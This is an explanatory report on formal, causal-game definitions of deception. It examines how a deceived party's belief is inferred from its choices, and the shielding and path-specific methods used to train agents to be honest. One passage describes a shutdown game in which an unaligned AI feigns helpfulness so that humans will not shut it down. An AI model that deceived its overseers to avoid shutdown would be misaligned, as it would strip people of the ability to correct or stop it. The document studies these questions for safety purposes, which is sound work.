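# Inferring a deceived party's beliefs from its decisions in causal models of deception

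## Deception, belief and causal models: the background

Deception, in the ordinary sense of the word, leaves somebody with a false belief. A seller who winds back a car's odometer deceives the buyer if the buyer then believes the car has done fewer miles than it has. Philosophers have long argued over the exact definition. Since at least the late 1990s, computer scientists have also tried to define deception formally, so that a program could check whether one agent in a model deceives another.

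In *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023) define deception using causal models of games. Their models contain no variable for what the deceived party believes, and they infer the belief from that party's choices. The question is how much of the ordinary notion of deception their definition keeps when it uses a choice in place of a belief.

In this report, the speaker is the party that may deceive, even if it signals by acting rather than talking. The target is the party at risk of being deceived.

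### What it takes to deceive someone

Ward and colleagues take their definition of deception from the philosopher Thomas Carson's 2010 book *Lying and Deception*. On Carson's account, a speaker deceives a target about a proposition p if the speaker intentionally causes the target to believe p, p is false, and the speaker does not believe p.

The word "intentionally" excludes accidents. In one case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Steffi has misled Paul, but on Carson's view she has not deceived him. Ward and colleagues give a similar case with two submarines, in which one honestly signals the position of a minefield but noise on the line garbles the message.

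The last clause, about what the speaker believes, excludes honest error. A tennis umpire who sees the ball correctly 99% of the time will sometimes call a ball in when it was out. The umpire means the player to believe the call, and the player ends up with a false belief, but the umpire believed it too. Carson's wording, "does not believe that p is true", is weaker than "believes that p is false". If Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but persuades Gertrude that it is, and the bridge is dangerous, he has deceived her even though he did not believe it was dangerous. Carson also discusses a stricter version, in which the speaker must know or believe that p is false, but the formal work builds on the weaker one.

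That leaves the target's belief. "Deceive" is a success verb, like "persuade" or "cure", so it applies only when the attempt succeeds. The traditional definition of lying requires only that a person make a statement they think false to another person, intending that person to believe it. It does not depend on how the other person reacts. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (Heidenreich, 2016) gives the example of an estate agent who lies about the quality of a parquet floor to a customer who is a skilled carpenter and sees through the lie. The agent has lied and has tried to deceive the customer, but failed.

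An attempt to deceive can also fail because the statement meant to mislead turns out to be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is false, but the comrade really is there. The prisoner lied and they believed him, but he did not deceive them about where the man was, because their belief was true. A person can also deceive without lying. Suppose Mary had a date last night with her former boyfriend, Valentino. When John asks whether she has seen Valentino this week, she answers truthfully that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which suggests that she has not seen him.

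To decide whether someone lied, or tried to deceive, one has to know what the speaker said, believed and intended. To decide whether the deception succeeded, one has to know what the target believes as well. The logical notation that Heidenreich reviews makes this easy to see. There B<sub>i</sub>p means that agent i believes p, I<sub>i</sub>p that i intends to make p true, and C<sub>ij</sub>p that i communicates p to j. The definition of lying that Heidenreich rates highest, by Chiaki Sakama and colleagues, is

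C<sub>ij</sub>p ∧ B<sub>i</sub>¬p ∧ I<sub>i</sub>B<sub>j</sub>p

In words, i tells j that p, believes p to be false, and intends j to believe p. The target's belief, B<sub>j</sub>p, occurs only inside the speaker's intention, so the formula can hold whether or not j believes p. A definition of successful deception also requires B<sub>j</sub>p itself to hold. A logic with a belief operator can simply add B<sub>j</sub>p to the formula, but a causal model has no such operator, so the truth value of B<sub>j</sub>p has to be determined another way.

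### Variables, equations and interventions

A structural causal model describes a situation with variables, and with equations that show how some of them depend on others. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, explain the idea with a forest fire. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if not, M be 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and F be 1 if the forest burns. If either event is enough to start a fire, the equation for F is

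F = max(L, M)

If both are needed, the equation is F = min(L, M). An exogenous variable, which the model takes as given, determines the values of L and M. It covers whatever makes storms form and arsonists act. L, M and F are endogenous, meaning that their values follow from the exogenous variable.

The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language. L and M determine F, but changing F does not affect either of them. If something else sets the forest alight, that does not make lightning strike.

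An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. Setting M to 0, for instance, stops the arsonist. The forest then burns exactly when lightning strikes in the either-is-enough model, and cannot burn in the both-needed model. Intervening differs from observing. A low barometer reading is good evidence of low air pressure, but forcing the needle up does not raise the pressure.

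Questions about what would have happened combine the two. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) lay out the standard procedure, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*. Suppose a ranger finds the forest burnt, knows that no lightning struck, and accepts the either-is-enough model. The ranger first infers from the evidence the exogenous fact that someone must have dropped a match. The ranger then intervenes to set M to 0 and recomputes F with everything else as it was. F comes out as 0, so without the match there would have been no fire.

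Under the but-for test, which courts use in tort cases, A caused B if both happened and B would not have happened but for A. The test fails when lightning and a match both start a forest fire and either would have sufficed, because the forest would still have burned if only one had been absent. It also fails when Suzy's rock shatters a bottle that Billy's rock would have shattered a moment later. In theories of actual causation, the question is therefore whether the outcome depends on the candidate cause under certain other circumstances, such as Billy's not throwing. Most of the work in developing these theories is deciding which circumstances count.

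Halpern and Hitchcock warn that the choice of variables is partly subjective, although once the variables are chosen, it is a matter of fact which equations describe the effects of interventions on them. After a car crash, for example, a traffic engineer may point to the design of the road and a sociologist to the pub beside it, and each can build a reasonable model. The choice is still constrained, because a model has to be apt, meaning fit to support causal verdicts about the case. Anyone who adds a variable for belief therefore needs to justify it.

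### Adding decisions: structural causal games

No one in the forest-fire model makes choices, and even the arsonist is represented only as a variable with a value. Deception requires at least two parties, each making choices based on what it can see and what it wants. Hammond and colleagues extend causal models to include such choices and call the result a structural causal game.

The game has three kinds of variable. Chance variables describe the environment, decision variables record what the agents do, and utility variables record how well each agent fares. The game specifies equations or probabilities for the chance and utility variables, but each agent supplies them for its own decision variables by choosing a policy. A policy is a rule that assigns a choice, or a probability for each choice, to everything the agent might observe. Information links, which Ward and colleagues draw as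 dotted arrows, run into a decision from each variable the agent observes before choosing. Once every agent has a policy, the game is an ordinary structural causal model, in which one can intervene as before.

Ward and colleagues' main example is a small war game. The speaker is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its type and either defends or retreats. The target sees that action but not the type, and either attacks or holds back. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak speaker or holding back against a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The speaker gets 2 if the target holds back. It also gets 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

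Suppose that the speaker always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. These are the speaker's payoffs against that target:

| Speaker's type | If it defends (no attack) | If it retreats (attack) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3 | 0 |
| Weak | 2 | 1 |

Both types do better by defending. The target, for its part, learns nothing from seeing a defence, since both types defend. Holding back earns it 0.9 on average and attacking 0.1. So neither side can gain by changing its own policy while the other's stays put, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. An honest speaker, one that defended when strong and retreated when weak, would not be in equilibrium. The target would attack every retreat, and the weak speaker would do better to defend. (The game does have a second equilibrium, in which both types retreat and the target attacks only a speaker that defends.)

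Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, train software agents on this same game. They describe an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. This makes interventions trickier in games than in forests, because it matters whether the agents know about the intervention when they choose their policies. If we force the speaker to retreat after both policies are set, the target follows its rule and attacks. If we announce beforehand that the speaker will have to retreat whatever its type, a retreat no longer carries any information, so the target falls back on the prior probability of 0.9 and doesn't attack.

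There is still little research that combines causal models with games, as Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) note in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*. They derive a game from a causal model, and the players' moves in the game are interventions on the model's variables.

So one time in ten, a weak speaker defends and the target leaves it alone. Ward and colleagues count this as deception and say the target falsely believes that the speaker is strong. Nothing in the game represents that belief, so they attribute it by comparing what the target does with what it would do if it knew the speaker's type.

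### Credence, belief and acceptance

"Belief" in this setting could mean at least three things.

A credence is a degree of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A credence of 0 means a person is certain that a proposition is false, 1 means they are certain it is true, and 0.5 means they find both equally likely. Philosophers often link credences to betting. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), someone thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed. Their credence that it is open is 0.75, so they should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is open.

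To believe something, in the plain sense, is to take it to be the case. Belief in this sense is probably not just high credence. Someone with one ticket in a large, fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that the ticket will lose and still treat the matter as open. The same person may simply believe, with a much lower credence, that their son is at school.

Acceptance is a policy about how to act. In the classic description, which Soter gives in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, accepting a proposition means using it as a premise in practical deliberation and action. A person accepts it for some purpose, more or less at will, whatever their credence in it.

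A defence lawyer can accept a claim without believing it. The traditional view, as Chemerinsky describes it in *Protecting Lawyers From Their Profession*, is that the lawyer argues for the client and leaves it to others to decide who is right. According to Justia's *The Right to Zealous Representation by Your Criminal Lawyer*, the lawyer owes the client zealous representation whether or not the lawyer thinks the client guilty. Some lawyers will argue only that the prosecution has not proved its case. But a lawyer who builds the whole defence on the client's innocence, while privately putting the chance of it at 0.3, accepts for the length of the trial that the client is innocent without believing it. Outside the trial, the same lawyer might well not rely on the client's innocence, for example when deciding whether to lend the client money. Someone can also believe a claim without accepting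 it. They may fully believe that a ladder is steady and still not rely on it before checking, because a fall would be so harmful.

In the war game, a target that reasons by probability has a credence of 0.9 that the speaker is strong, the same as before the speaker moved. It still acts exactly as it would if it were certain, and in that sense it accepts that the speaker is strong. Ward and colleagues know that belief and acceptance differ, but they deliberately equate the two because they argue that acceptance is the relevant notion for agents with incentives to influence one another's behaviour. They also want definitions that refer only to behaviour, to avoid the dispute over whether AI systems have minds to which one could ascribe beliefs. This second reason is a good one when the AI system is the speaker, but it is weaker when the target is a human being, since hardly anyone doubts that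 people have beliefs.

### What a modeller can observe

The strongest reason for inferring beliefs from behaviour may be practical. A record of a conversation between a person and a chatbot contains the messages and perhaps what the person did next, such as buying the product, taking the pill or closing the window, but not what the person believed.

Some philosophers once hoped to define belief through behaviour, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects the standard cases against doing so. Someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry and think the umbrella will help. A Muscovite who thought in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason to behave like someone who approved of them. A person who is suddenly paralysed keeps their beliefs but can act on almost none of them. The war game avoids the umbrella problem only because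 the model specifies what the target wants. Nobody does this for real people, and Ward and colleagues list as a limitation that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions. To assign a value to the target's belief, a modeller has to either ask the target or infer the belief from what the target chose.

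## Computing a target's belief from its decision

Ward and colleagues infer a target's belief from its decision. They define an agent as believing a proposition if it acts as though it knows the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it known the proposition was false. To apply this definition, a modeller needs the game, the policies both players have settled on, and a way to rerun the target's decision with extra information.

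### The test, step by step

The modeller first picks a proposition, φ, which must be a statement about the values of variables in the game, such as "the speaker is strong", or a logical combination of such statements. The test does not cover propositions about anything the model leaves out.

The next step is to find the target's actual decision, d. A setting specifies the outcome of everything left to chance, which in the war game is just the speaker's type. Together, the setting and both players' policies determine the value of every variable, including d.

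The modeller then adds an information link from φ to that decision, so the target sees whether φ is true before it chooses. The target may then adopt a new policy. Let d<sub>true</sub> be what it does on seeing that φ is true, and d<sub>false</sub> what it does on seeing that φ is false. Only one of these observations would be accurate in any one setting, but the new policy specifies a decision for each.

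Comparing the three decisions gives one of three results:

- The target believes φ if d = d<sub>true</sub> and d ≠ d<sub>false</sub>.
- The target believes not-φ if d = d<sub>false</sub> and d ≠ d<sub>true</sub>.
- Otherwise the test attributes neither belief.

The second line applies the same test to not-φ. Ward and colleagues use the inequalities to require that the agent's behaviour respond to φ, meaning that d<sub>true</sub> and d<sub>false</sub> differ. Without this requirement, someone who carries an umbrella every day, whatever the forecast, would count as believing both that it will rain and that it won't, because they would carry it whichever they knew to be true. Since their behaviour doesn't depend on rain, we can't infer from it what they expect.

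A target can also respond to φ and still be assigned neither belief. Suppose the target in the war game could also send out scouts for a sure payoff of 0.95. With a credence of 0.9 that the speaker is strong, it would earn only 0.9 on average by holding back, so it sends the scouts. If it knew the speaker's type, it could earn 1 by attacking a weak speaker or holding back against a strong one. Sending scouts matches neither of these informed choices, so the test attributes no belief, even though having the option to send scouts doesn't change the target's confidence that the speaker is strong.

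### The war game worked through

Let φ be "the speaker is strong", and take the equilibrium in which the speaker always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A target that could see the speaker's type would attack a weak speaker and leave a strong one alone, because that earns it 1 every time. So d<sub>true</sub> is to hold back and d<sub>false</sub> is to attack. (The speaker might change its own policy if it learned that the target could see its type. Here that makes no difference, since the target's payoff depends only on the speaker's type and the target's own choice.)

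| Speaker's type | Probability | Speaker's action | Target's decision | If it saw "strong" | If it saw "weak" | Attributed belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.9 | Defend | Hold back | Hold back | Attack | "Strong" (true) |
| Weak | 0.1 | Defend | Hold back | Hold back | Attack | "Strong" (false) |

The target gets the same belief in both rows, and in the second row the belief is false.

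The target's false belief in φ is one of three conditions in Ward and colleagues' definition of deception. The speaker must also intend to bring about the target's decision and must not believe φ.

They also define intention with a counterfactual. A speaker intends an outcome if it acted to get that outcome, so that it would have chosen differently had the outcome been guaranteed. If the target were never going to attack, the speaker would do best with the honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak, which would earn it 3 either way. But the target does attack speakers that retreat, so the honest policy earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 on average, while always defending earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. A weak speaker defends to avoid the attack, so the intention condition holds. The target's average payoff is then 0.9, lower than the 1 it would get from an honest speaker.

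This condition concerns the target's decision, whereas on Carson's account the deceiver intends the target's belief. Without a further restriction, it would count every influential speaker whose audience ends up mistaken as a deceiver. Ward and colleagues therefore add that an agent intends only the best outcome it could bring about in the variable it influences. The submarine that honestly signals the minefield's position wants the other boat to steer clear, so it does not intend the wrong course the boat takes because of noise on the line.

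The game's other equilibrium is a harder case for the definition. Both types retreat, and the target attacks only a speaker that defends. The target again holds back every time, so by the test it again believes that the speaker is strong. That belief is false when the speaker is weak, yet the weak speaker has done just what an honest weak speaker would do. Whether it has deceived the target depends on the wording of the intention condition. Ward and colleagues ask whether the agent would have made another decision if the outcome had been guaranteed, and a weak speaker would have retreated anyway. Sahbane and colleagues ask whether it would have chosen another policy, and it would have, because a strong speaker would then defend. The weak speaker therefore counts as a deceiver on their wording, which seems wrong.

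### The same test applied to the speaker

The third condition also depends on what the speaker believes, and here the test gives a strange result. The speaker observes its own type, so a weak speaker knows, in any ordinary sense, that it is weak. But the speaker defends whatever its type, so its action does not respond to φ, and the test assigns it no belief about its strength.

Ward and colleagues rely on this to show that the third condition holds. The speaker's action does not respond to φ, so the speaker does not believe φ. Their conclusion is right, but the same reasoning shows that a strong speaker does not believe it is strong. At the same point, Sahbane and colleagues write that the speaker does not believe it is weak. This is probably a slip, since the definition calls for "strong", although the statement is also true under the test.

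None of this changes the verdict for a weak speaker that knows it is weak, since Carson's clause requires only that the speaker not believe φ. It matters more for honest mistakes, which the clause is meant to exclude. The tennis umpire does not count as deceiving because the call depends on what the umpire sees. But suppose a weak speaker sincerely believes it is strong and would have defended in any case. Under the test, this speaker does not believe φ either, so it meets the third condition, and only the intention condition could still rule out deception.

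A small change in the definition's wording can also exclude the war game, the standard example of deception. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, adapt the definition to algorithms as part of a scheme for classifying risky research. They also take acceptance to mean acting as though a proposition is true. Their third condition is that the algorithm does not operate as though φ is true, which they explain as meaning that its behaviour would differ if φ were true. The speaker in the war game does not meet this condition, because it would still defend if it were strong.

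### Checking for deception during training

Sahbane and colleagues turned the definition into a program. Their deception check takes a game, both players' policies, a proposition φ and a reference policy for the speaker, which serves as the alternative in the intention test. For every possible setting, it computes whether the speaker intends the target's decision, whether each player believes φ, and whether φ is true. It reports deception if the definition's three conditions all hold in any setting. Because it tries every setting, it cannot miss a case that meets the definition or flag one that doesn't.

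They used the check as a shield, a monitor that replaces unsafe behaviour with safe behaviour. Training starts from a policy known to be honest. Whenever the program finds a policy that would earn the speaker more, it runs the check and adopts the policy only if the check finds no deception. The target keeps its equilibrium policy throughout.

The comparison method, path-specific objectives, works without inferring the target's beliefs. It cuts the causal path from the speaker's action to the target's decision during training, so the speaker gains nothing by influencing the target. This works well in the war game, where the speaker's only remaining reward is the 1 it gets for the action that suits its type, so it learns to defend when strong and retreat when weak.

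Their second game is a guessing game. A number X is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and a switch Y is on one time in ten. The speaker sees both and reports a number. The target sees only the report and bets on X. The speaker earns something when the bet is right, but when the switch is on it earns more if the target bets on the next number up (with 0 following 2). A deceptive speaker reports X truthfully when the switch is off and reports the next number when it is on. The target still does best by betting on the reported number, which is correct nine times in ten.

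Suppose X is 0, the switch is on, and the speaker reports 1. The target bets on 1. It would also do so if it knew that X was 1, but not if it knew that X was not 1, so according to the test it falsely believes that X is 1. The test's result for the speaker is more sensible here than in the war game. With the switch on, a speaker that saw a 1 would have reported 2, so this speaker is not acting as though X is 1, and according to the test it believes that X is not 1.

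| Training method | War game | Guessing game |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | Deceptive, highest reward | Deceptive, highest reward |
| Path-specific objectives | Honest, best honest reward | Not deceptive, but learns nothing |
| Shielding | Honest, best honest reward | Honest, best honest reward |

Path-specific objectives fail in the guessing game because the speaker's entire reward comes through the target's bet. Once that path is cut, every policy earns the same reward, so the speaker has nothing to learn from and the target has no information about X. The method prevents deception by ruling out all influence, including teaching, persuading and coordinating. Shielding can allow honest influence because it checks what the target ends up believing.

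These results do not show that the test identifies beliefs correctly, because the check only applies the definition and the experiments have no other measure of belief to compare it with. Sahbane and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and acknowledge its limits. Both games last a single step, and anyone can work out the best policies without training. The exhaustive check could become intractable in a larger game, so they suggest sampling settings there instead. Shielding also needs a safe policy to start from, and no one knows whether it reliably converges on a good one.

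### The case for acceptance

On this definition, a target that is only 90% sure believes outright. Ward and colleagues defend this mainly on the grounds that acceptance is what matters to a speaker trying to influence behaviour. In the war game, for example, a weak speaker earns 2 if the target holds back, whether the target is certain, fairly confident or merely acting on the odds.

The test is also practical for artificial targets. Sahbane and colleagues have the game and can work out its best policy, so they can find out what their target would do if it saw the speaker's type. They don't need to decide whether the program has a mind.

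*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) claims that an agent with no beliefs cannot really mislead, and that the worry about scheming AI is intrinsically about beliefs and desires. The paper is concerned with deceivers, but one of its observations also makes it harder to infer a target's beliefs when the target is a language model. A language model's beliefs shift easily with the context, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. To run the test on a language model, one would have to add "φ is true" to its context and see what it does. If its behaviour changed, it might have learned φ, or it might only be playing a role.

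Ward and colleagues concede that beliefs are difficult to identify from behaviour. They also concede that their account treats belief as all or nothing, so it may measure deception less precisely than a continuous scale would. In the war game, the target holds back whenever it thinks the speaker is more likely strong than weak. A lie that raised its credence that the speaker is strong from 0.51 to 0.99 would leave the attributed belief unchanged, while one that raised it from 0.49 to 0.51 would change the attributed belief from "weak" to "strong".

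### Leaving belief out altogether

*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022), written by the same three researchers a year earlier, defines an incentive to deceive without referring to belief. At an equilibrium, a speaker has an incentive to influence the target's decision if the target would have decided differently had the speaker played a suboptimal policy. The speaker has an incentive to signal some fact if the incentive to influence disappears once the target can observe that fact. It has an incentive to deceive the target about the fact if, in addition, the target behaves differently than it would if it observed the truth.

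The main example is a shutdown game. An AI is aligned or unaligned with equal probability, and only the AI knows which. It chooses whether to help humans, and a human sees this choice and decides whether to shut it down. The AI gains 1 if its action suits its type and loses 1 otherwise. It also gains 10 if it stays on and loses 10 if it is shut down. The human gains 1 for shutting down an unaligned AI or sparing an aligned one, and loses 1 for either mistake. At equilibrium, both types help and the human never shuts the AI down. An unaligned AI gets 9 by helping, but would get −9 if it revealed its type by not helping. A human who could see the AI's type would shut down every unaligned AI, so an unaligned AI has an incentive to deceive.

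In this game, the later belief test implies that the human believes the AI is aligned, because the human leaves the AI on, would leave it on if they knew it was aligned, and would shut it down if they knew it wasn't. Few people would call this a belief, since both types of AI help, so the human's credence is still 0.5 and shutting the AI down would earn the same on average as leaving it on. The 2022 definition avoids the problem because it requires only that the human would have acted differently if better informed.

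The two approaches also disagree about a target that hedges. When the speaker is weak, a target that sends out scouts acts differently than it would if it knew the truth, so it meets the last condition of the 2022 definition. But it has no false belief under the 2023 test, because it is not acting as if the speaker were strong either.

The 2022 definition requires neither belief nor intention, so it covers a wide range of cases. In one example, an AI is rewarded for predicting where a diamond is, in coordinates too precise for any human to follow. The human learns nothing and has to guess whether the diamond is still in its vault. Under the definition, the AI has an incentive to deceive, although it gains nothing from the human's confusion. The 2023 intention condition would exclude this case. The definition can also count a case in which an AI withholds an intelligence report that it has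 not read from a human who can launch nuclear weapons. Ward and colleagues regard this breadth as both a strength and a weakness. A guarantee against deception in this wide sense is strong, but the definition cannot distinguish intended deception from a side effect.

They also prove that if the speaker affects the target's payoff only through the target's own decision, no policy is better for the target than a truthful one. In the war game, which satisfies this condition, the target loses 0.1 on average. But they admit that a speaker's action may both signal a fact and influence the target in some other way, and that it is unclear how to separate the two effects without modelling beliefs explicitly.

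### Definitions from the study of animal signals

Biologists had faced the same difficulty for decades, because they study deceit in animals whose beliefs, if any, are very hard to measure. Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, start from Mitchell's 1986 definition. By this definition, deception occurs when a receiver registers a signal Y, responds in a way that is appropriate if Y means X, and X is not the case. For example, one animal flees when another gives an alarm call, but there is no predator.

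Searcy and Nowicki's phrase "appropriate if Y means X" plays the same role as Ward and colleagues' "acts as though φ is true", but it rests on different evidence. Ward and colleagues ask what the target would do with more information. Searcy and Nowicki infer from many signals that an alarm call means "predator" to the receiver, because signallers usually call when a predator is present and receivers respond by fleeing. They regard mental states as "largely irrelevant" to their question, because a false alarm harms the receiver as much whether or not it can form a belief.

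Under Mitchell's definition, an animal that calls by mistake also deceives. Searcy and Nowicki therefore require the response to benefit the signaller, meaning that it leaves more of its genes to later generations. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) apply this definition to AI systems that talk to people, with benefit measured by, for instance, the reward the system was trained on. They add that withholding a signal can deceive. Searcy and Nowicki left this out because rivals and potential mates do not owe each other information, but people expect an AI assistant to cooperate. Ward and colleagues drew on this proposal for their 2022 definition.

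A deceiver's benefit is easier to measure than its intention, but requiring benefit does not fully exclude accidental deception. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and hides the fact, and it may well profit, but it does not hide the trade for the sake of any effect on anyone. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, construct a game in which a sender earns 4 from a misleading signal and would earn 0 if the receiver knew the truth. The sender benefits from misleading the receiver, but it could have earned 12 from a different signal that misled no one, so sending the misleading one may be a fluke.

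*Formalizing Deception*, an online forum post, proposes a purely behavioural definition. It counts a police officer's observations of a suspect as deceptive if an all-knowing observer who shared the officer's goals would prefer the officer not to have made them. Under this definition, an innocent man's true statement that he was the last to see the victim alive can be deceptive, and his successful false alibi is not. Ward and colleagues avoid the first result by requiring the target to believe a specific false proposition.

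Fallis and Lewis have a more basic disagreement with Ward and colleagues, about what it takes to mislead. On their account, a signal misleads a receiver only if it moves the receiver's probabilities further from the truth. A signal that the sender gives in every state leaves those probabilities unchanged, so it is uninformative rather than misleading. The speaker that always defends sends such a signal, and the target's probability that it faces a strong speaker stays at 0.9 after it sees the defence. On Fallis and Lewis's account, then, the weak speaker does not deceive the target but keeps it in the dark, a phrase they take from Carson.

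The dispute depends on what the weak speaker's defence is compared with. The defence changes the target's decision if the alternative is to retreat, as an honest speaker would have done, revealing its weakness, but not if the alternative is silence. The decision-based test uses only the target's final belief, so it cannot distinguish a false belief that the speaker produced from one that the target already had. Carson's account requires the deceiver to cause the belief, so it supports Fallis and Lewis if the target already held the belief. However, if the target expected weak speakers to retreat, it could reasonably complain that it had been tricked.

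Fallis and Lewis reluctantly accepted that, on their position, a famous case of mimicry is not deception. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signals of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Once the practice is established, the signal means only that a female of one genus or the other is nearby, which is true. In a later paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, they offer a new account of what signals mean, on which mimicry does mislead the receiver. Martínez's *Deception as Cooperation* raises the opposite worry, that functional definitions count some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive.

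*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) brings belief back into this tradition. In its definition, the receiver forms a belief in response to the signal and then acts on it. The signal is deceptive if the action benefits or could benefit the signaller, the action is a rational response to the belief, and the belief is at odds with the signaller's own. The belief need not be false, so the interrogators' belief in Sartre's story would meet the last condition even though the comrade really was in the cemetery. The definition doesn't specify which model of rational choice connects the belief to the action, so a modeller who sees only the action has to choose one before inferring the belief.

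## Separating what the target believes from what it wants

The decision-based test infers the target's belief from its choice, but the belief it attributes changes with the target's payoffs, even if the target's credence stays the same. The inference looks easy in the war game because the game specifies what the target wants.

### How the stakes change the attributed belief

Suppose the speaker always defends, as before, but attacking a weak speaker now pays the target *a* instead of 1. Holding back against a strong speaker still pays 1, and either mistake pays 0. If the target's credence that the speaker is strong is c, it earns c on average by holding back and a(1 − c) by attacking. It therefore holds back only if c ≥ a(1 − c), which rearranges to

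c ≥ a / (1 + a)

The target learns nothing from the defence, so its credence is 0.9 whatever the value of a. (A speaker that knew the target would attack anyway might stop bluffing, so this illustration holds the speaker's policy fixed.)

| Payoff for attacking a weak speaker (a) | Credence needed to hold back | What a target with credence 0.9 does | Attributed belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Holds back | "Strong" |
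| 4 | 0.8 | Holds back | "Strong" |
| 9 | 0.9 | Either | Depends on its choice |
| 19 | 0.95 | Attacks | "Weak" |

At a = 19, the target earns 1.9 on average by attacking and 0.9 by holding back, so it attacks. It would also attack if it knew the speaker was weak, but not if it knew the speaker was strong. By Ward and colleagues' test, the target therefore believes that the speaker is weak, although it gives that only a one in ten chance. This attributed belief is false nine times in ten, even though nobody has misled the target. Under this test, a weak speaker that bluffs also no longer counts as a deceiver, although the bluff leaves the target exactly as confident that the speaker is strong as in the original game.

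The same thing happens with insurance. Someone who insures their house against fire would also buy the policy if they knew the house was going to burn, but not if they knew it wasn't. The test therefore wrongly implies that they believe their house will burn down.

Rerunning the target's decision with extra information does not help here, because a target that knows the speaker's type makes the same choices at a = 1 as at a = 19. From those choices we can infer which action it prefers against each type of speaker, strong or weak, but not the ratio of what it has to gain in the two cases, and the threshold depends on that ratio.

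### Varying the stakes

A modeller who can change the stakes can use this dependence to measure the target's credence. If the target holds back at a = 4, its credence is at least 0.8. If it attacks at a = 19, its credence is at most 0.95. Testing more values of a narrows the range. A target that also holds back at 7 and attacks at 12 has a credence between 0.875 and about 0.92. The value of a at which the target switches gives its credence exactly, so a target that switches at 9 has a credence of 0.9.

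This captures much of what the all-or-nothing test misses. A lie that raised the target's credence from 0.51 to 0.99 made no difference to the attributed belief in the original game, but here it would move the switching point from about 1 to 99.

The method works only if the target's credence stays the same from one offer to the next. In the war game, the modeller would have to change the stakes after the speaker had moved and without the speaker expecting it. Otherwise a defence might mean something different at each value of a. The target might also treat the offer itself as evidence, for example by inferring from a prize of 19 for attacking a weak speaker that weak speakers are rare.

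The payoffs also have to measure what the outcomes are worth to the target. When the target is a person, the modeller usually knows only the amounts of money. Suppose someone values money by its square root, so that £4 is worth twice as much to them as £1, and £19 about 4.4 times as much. If they hold back when the prize is £4 and attack when it is £19, their credence lies between 0.67 and 0.81. A modeller who assumed that they valued money in proportion to the amount would have put it between 0.8 and 0.95.

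### Deriving credences from preferences

The philosopher Frank Ramsey answered the money problem in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926. His method starts with what he called an ethically neutral proposition, one that the person doesn't care about in itself, such as that a coin will land heads. If the person prefers one prize to another but doesn't mind which prize goes with heads and which with tails, their credence in heads is 0.5.

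We can then use the coin to measure how much someone values each prize. If they are equally happy with £4 for certain and with a toss for £16 or nothing, £16 is worth twice as much to them as £4. Once we know these values, we can measure their other credences through bets, like the one on whether the restaurant is open.

Such methods rest on mathematical results called representation theorems. A representation theorem proves that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if they were maximising expected utility, given some set of credences and utilities. One such axiom is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Ramsey only sketched his theorem. Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, calls it somewhat incomplete and offers a new one that does not use ethically neutral propositions.

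The statistician Leonard Savage published the most influential representation theorem in 1954. It derives probabilities from a person's preferences among actions, but these probabilities are unique only if each outcome is worth the same to the person in every state of the world. When an outcome's value varies with the state, economists call this state-dependent utility.

Suppose target A has a credence of 0.9 that the speaker is strong, and values payoffs equally whether the speaker is strong or weak. Target B has a credence of only 0.5, but values each unit of payoff nine times as much if the speaker is strong, perhaps because the payoffs are in grain and a strong neighbour means a long siege. The table gives the expected value of each action to each target, including sending scouts for a sure payoff of 0.95.

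| Action | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Attack, a = 4 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Attack, a = 9 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Attack, a = 19 | 1.9 | 9.5 |
| Send scouts | 0.95 | 4.75 |

B's figure is five times A's in every row, and it would be for any other action too. The two targets therefore rank all actions in the same order, so changing the stakes can't distinguish them. Measuring the prizes with a coin doesn't help either, because it shows how much a target values one prize relative to another, but not whether the same prize is worth more to it in one state than in the other. Scoring rules, which pay people for accurate forecasts, have the same problem, since the payment may also be worth more in one state.

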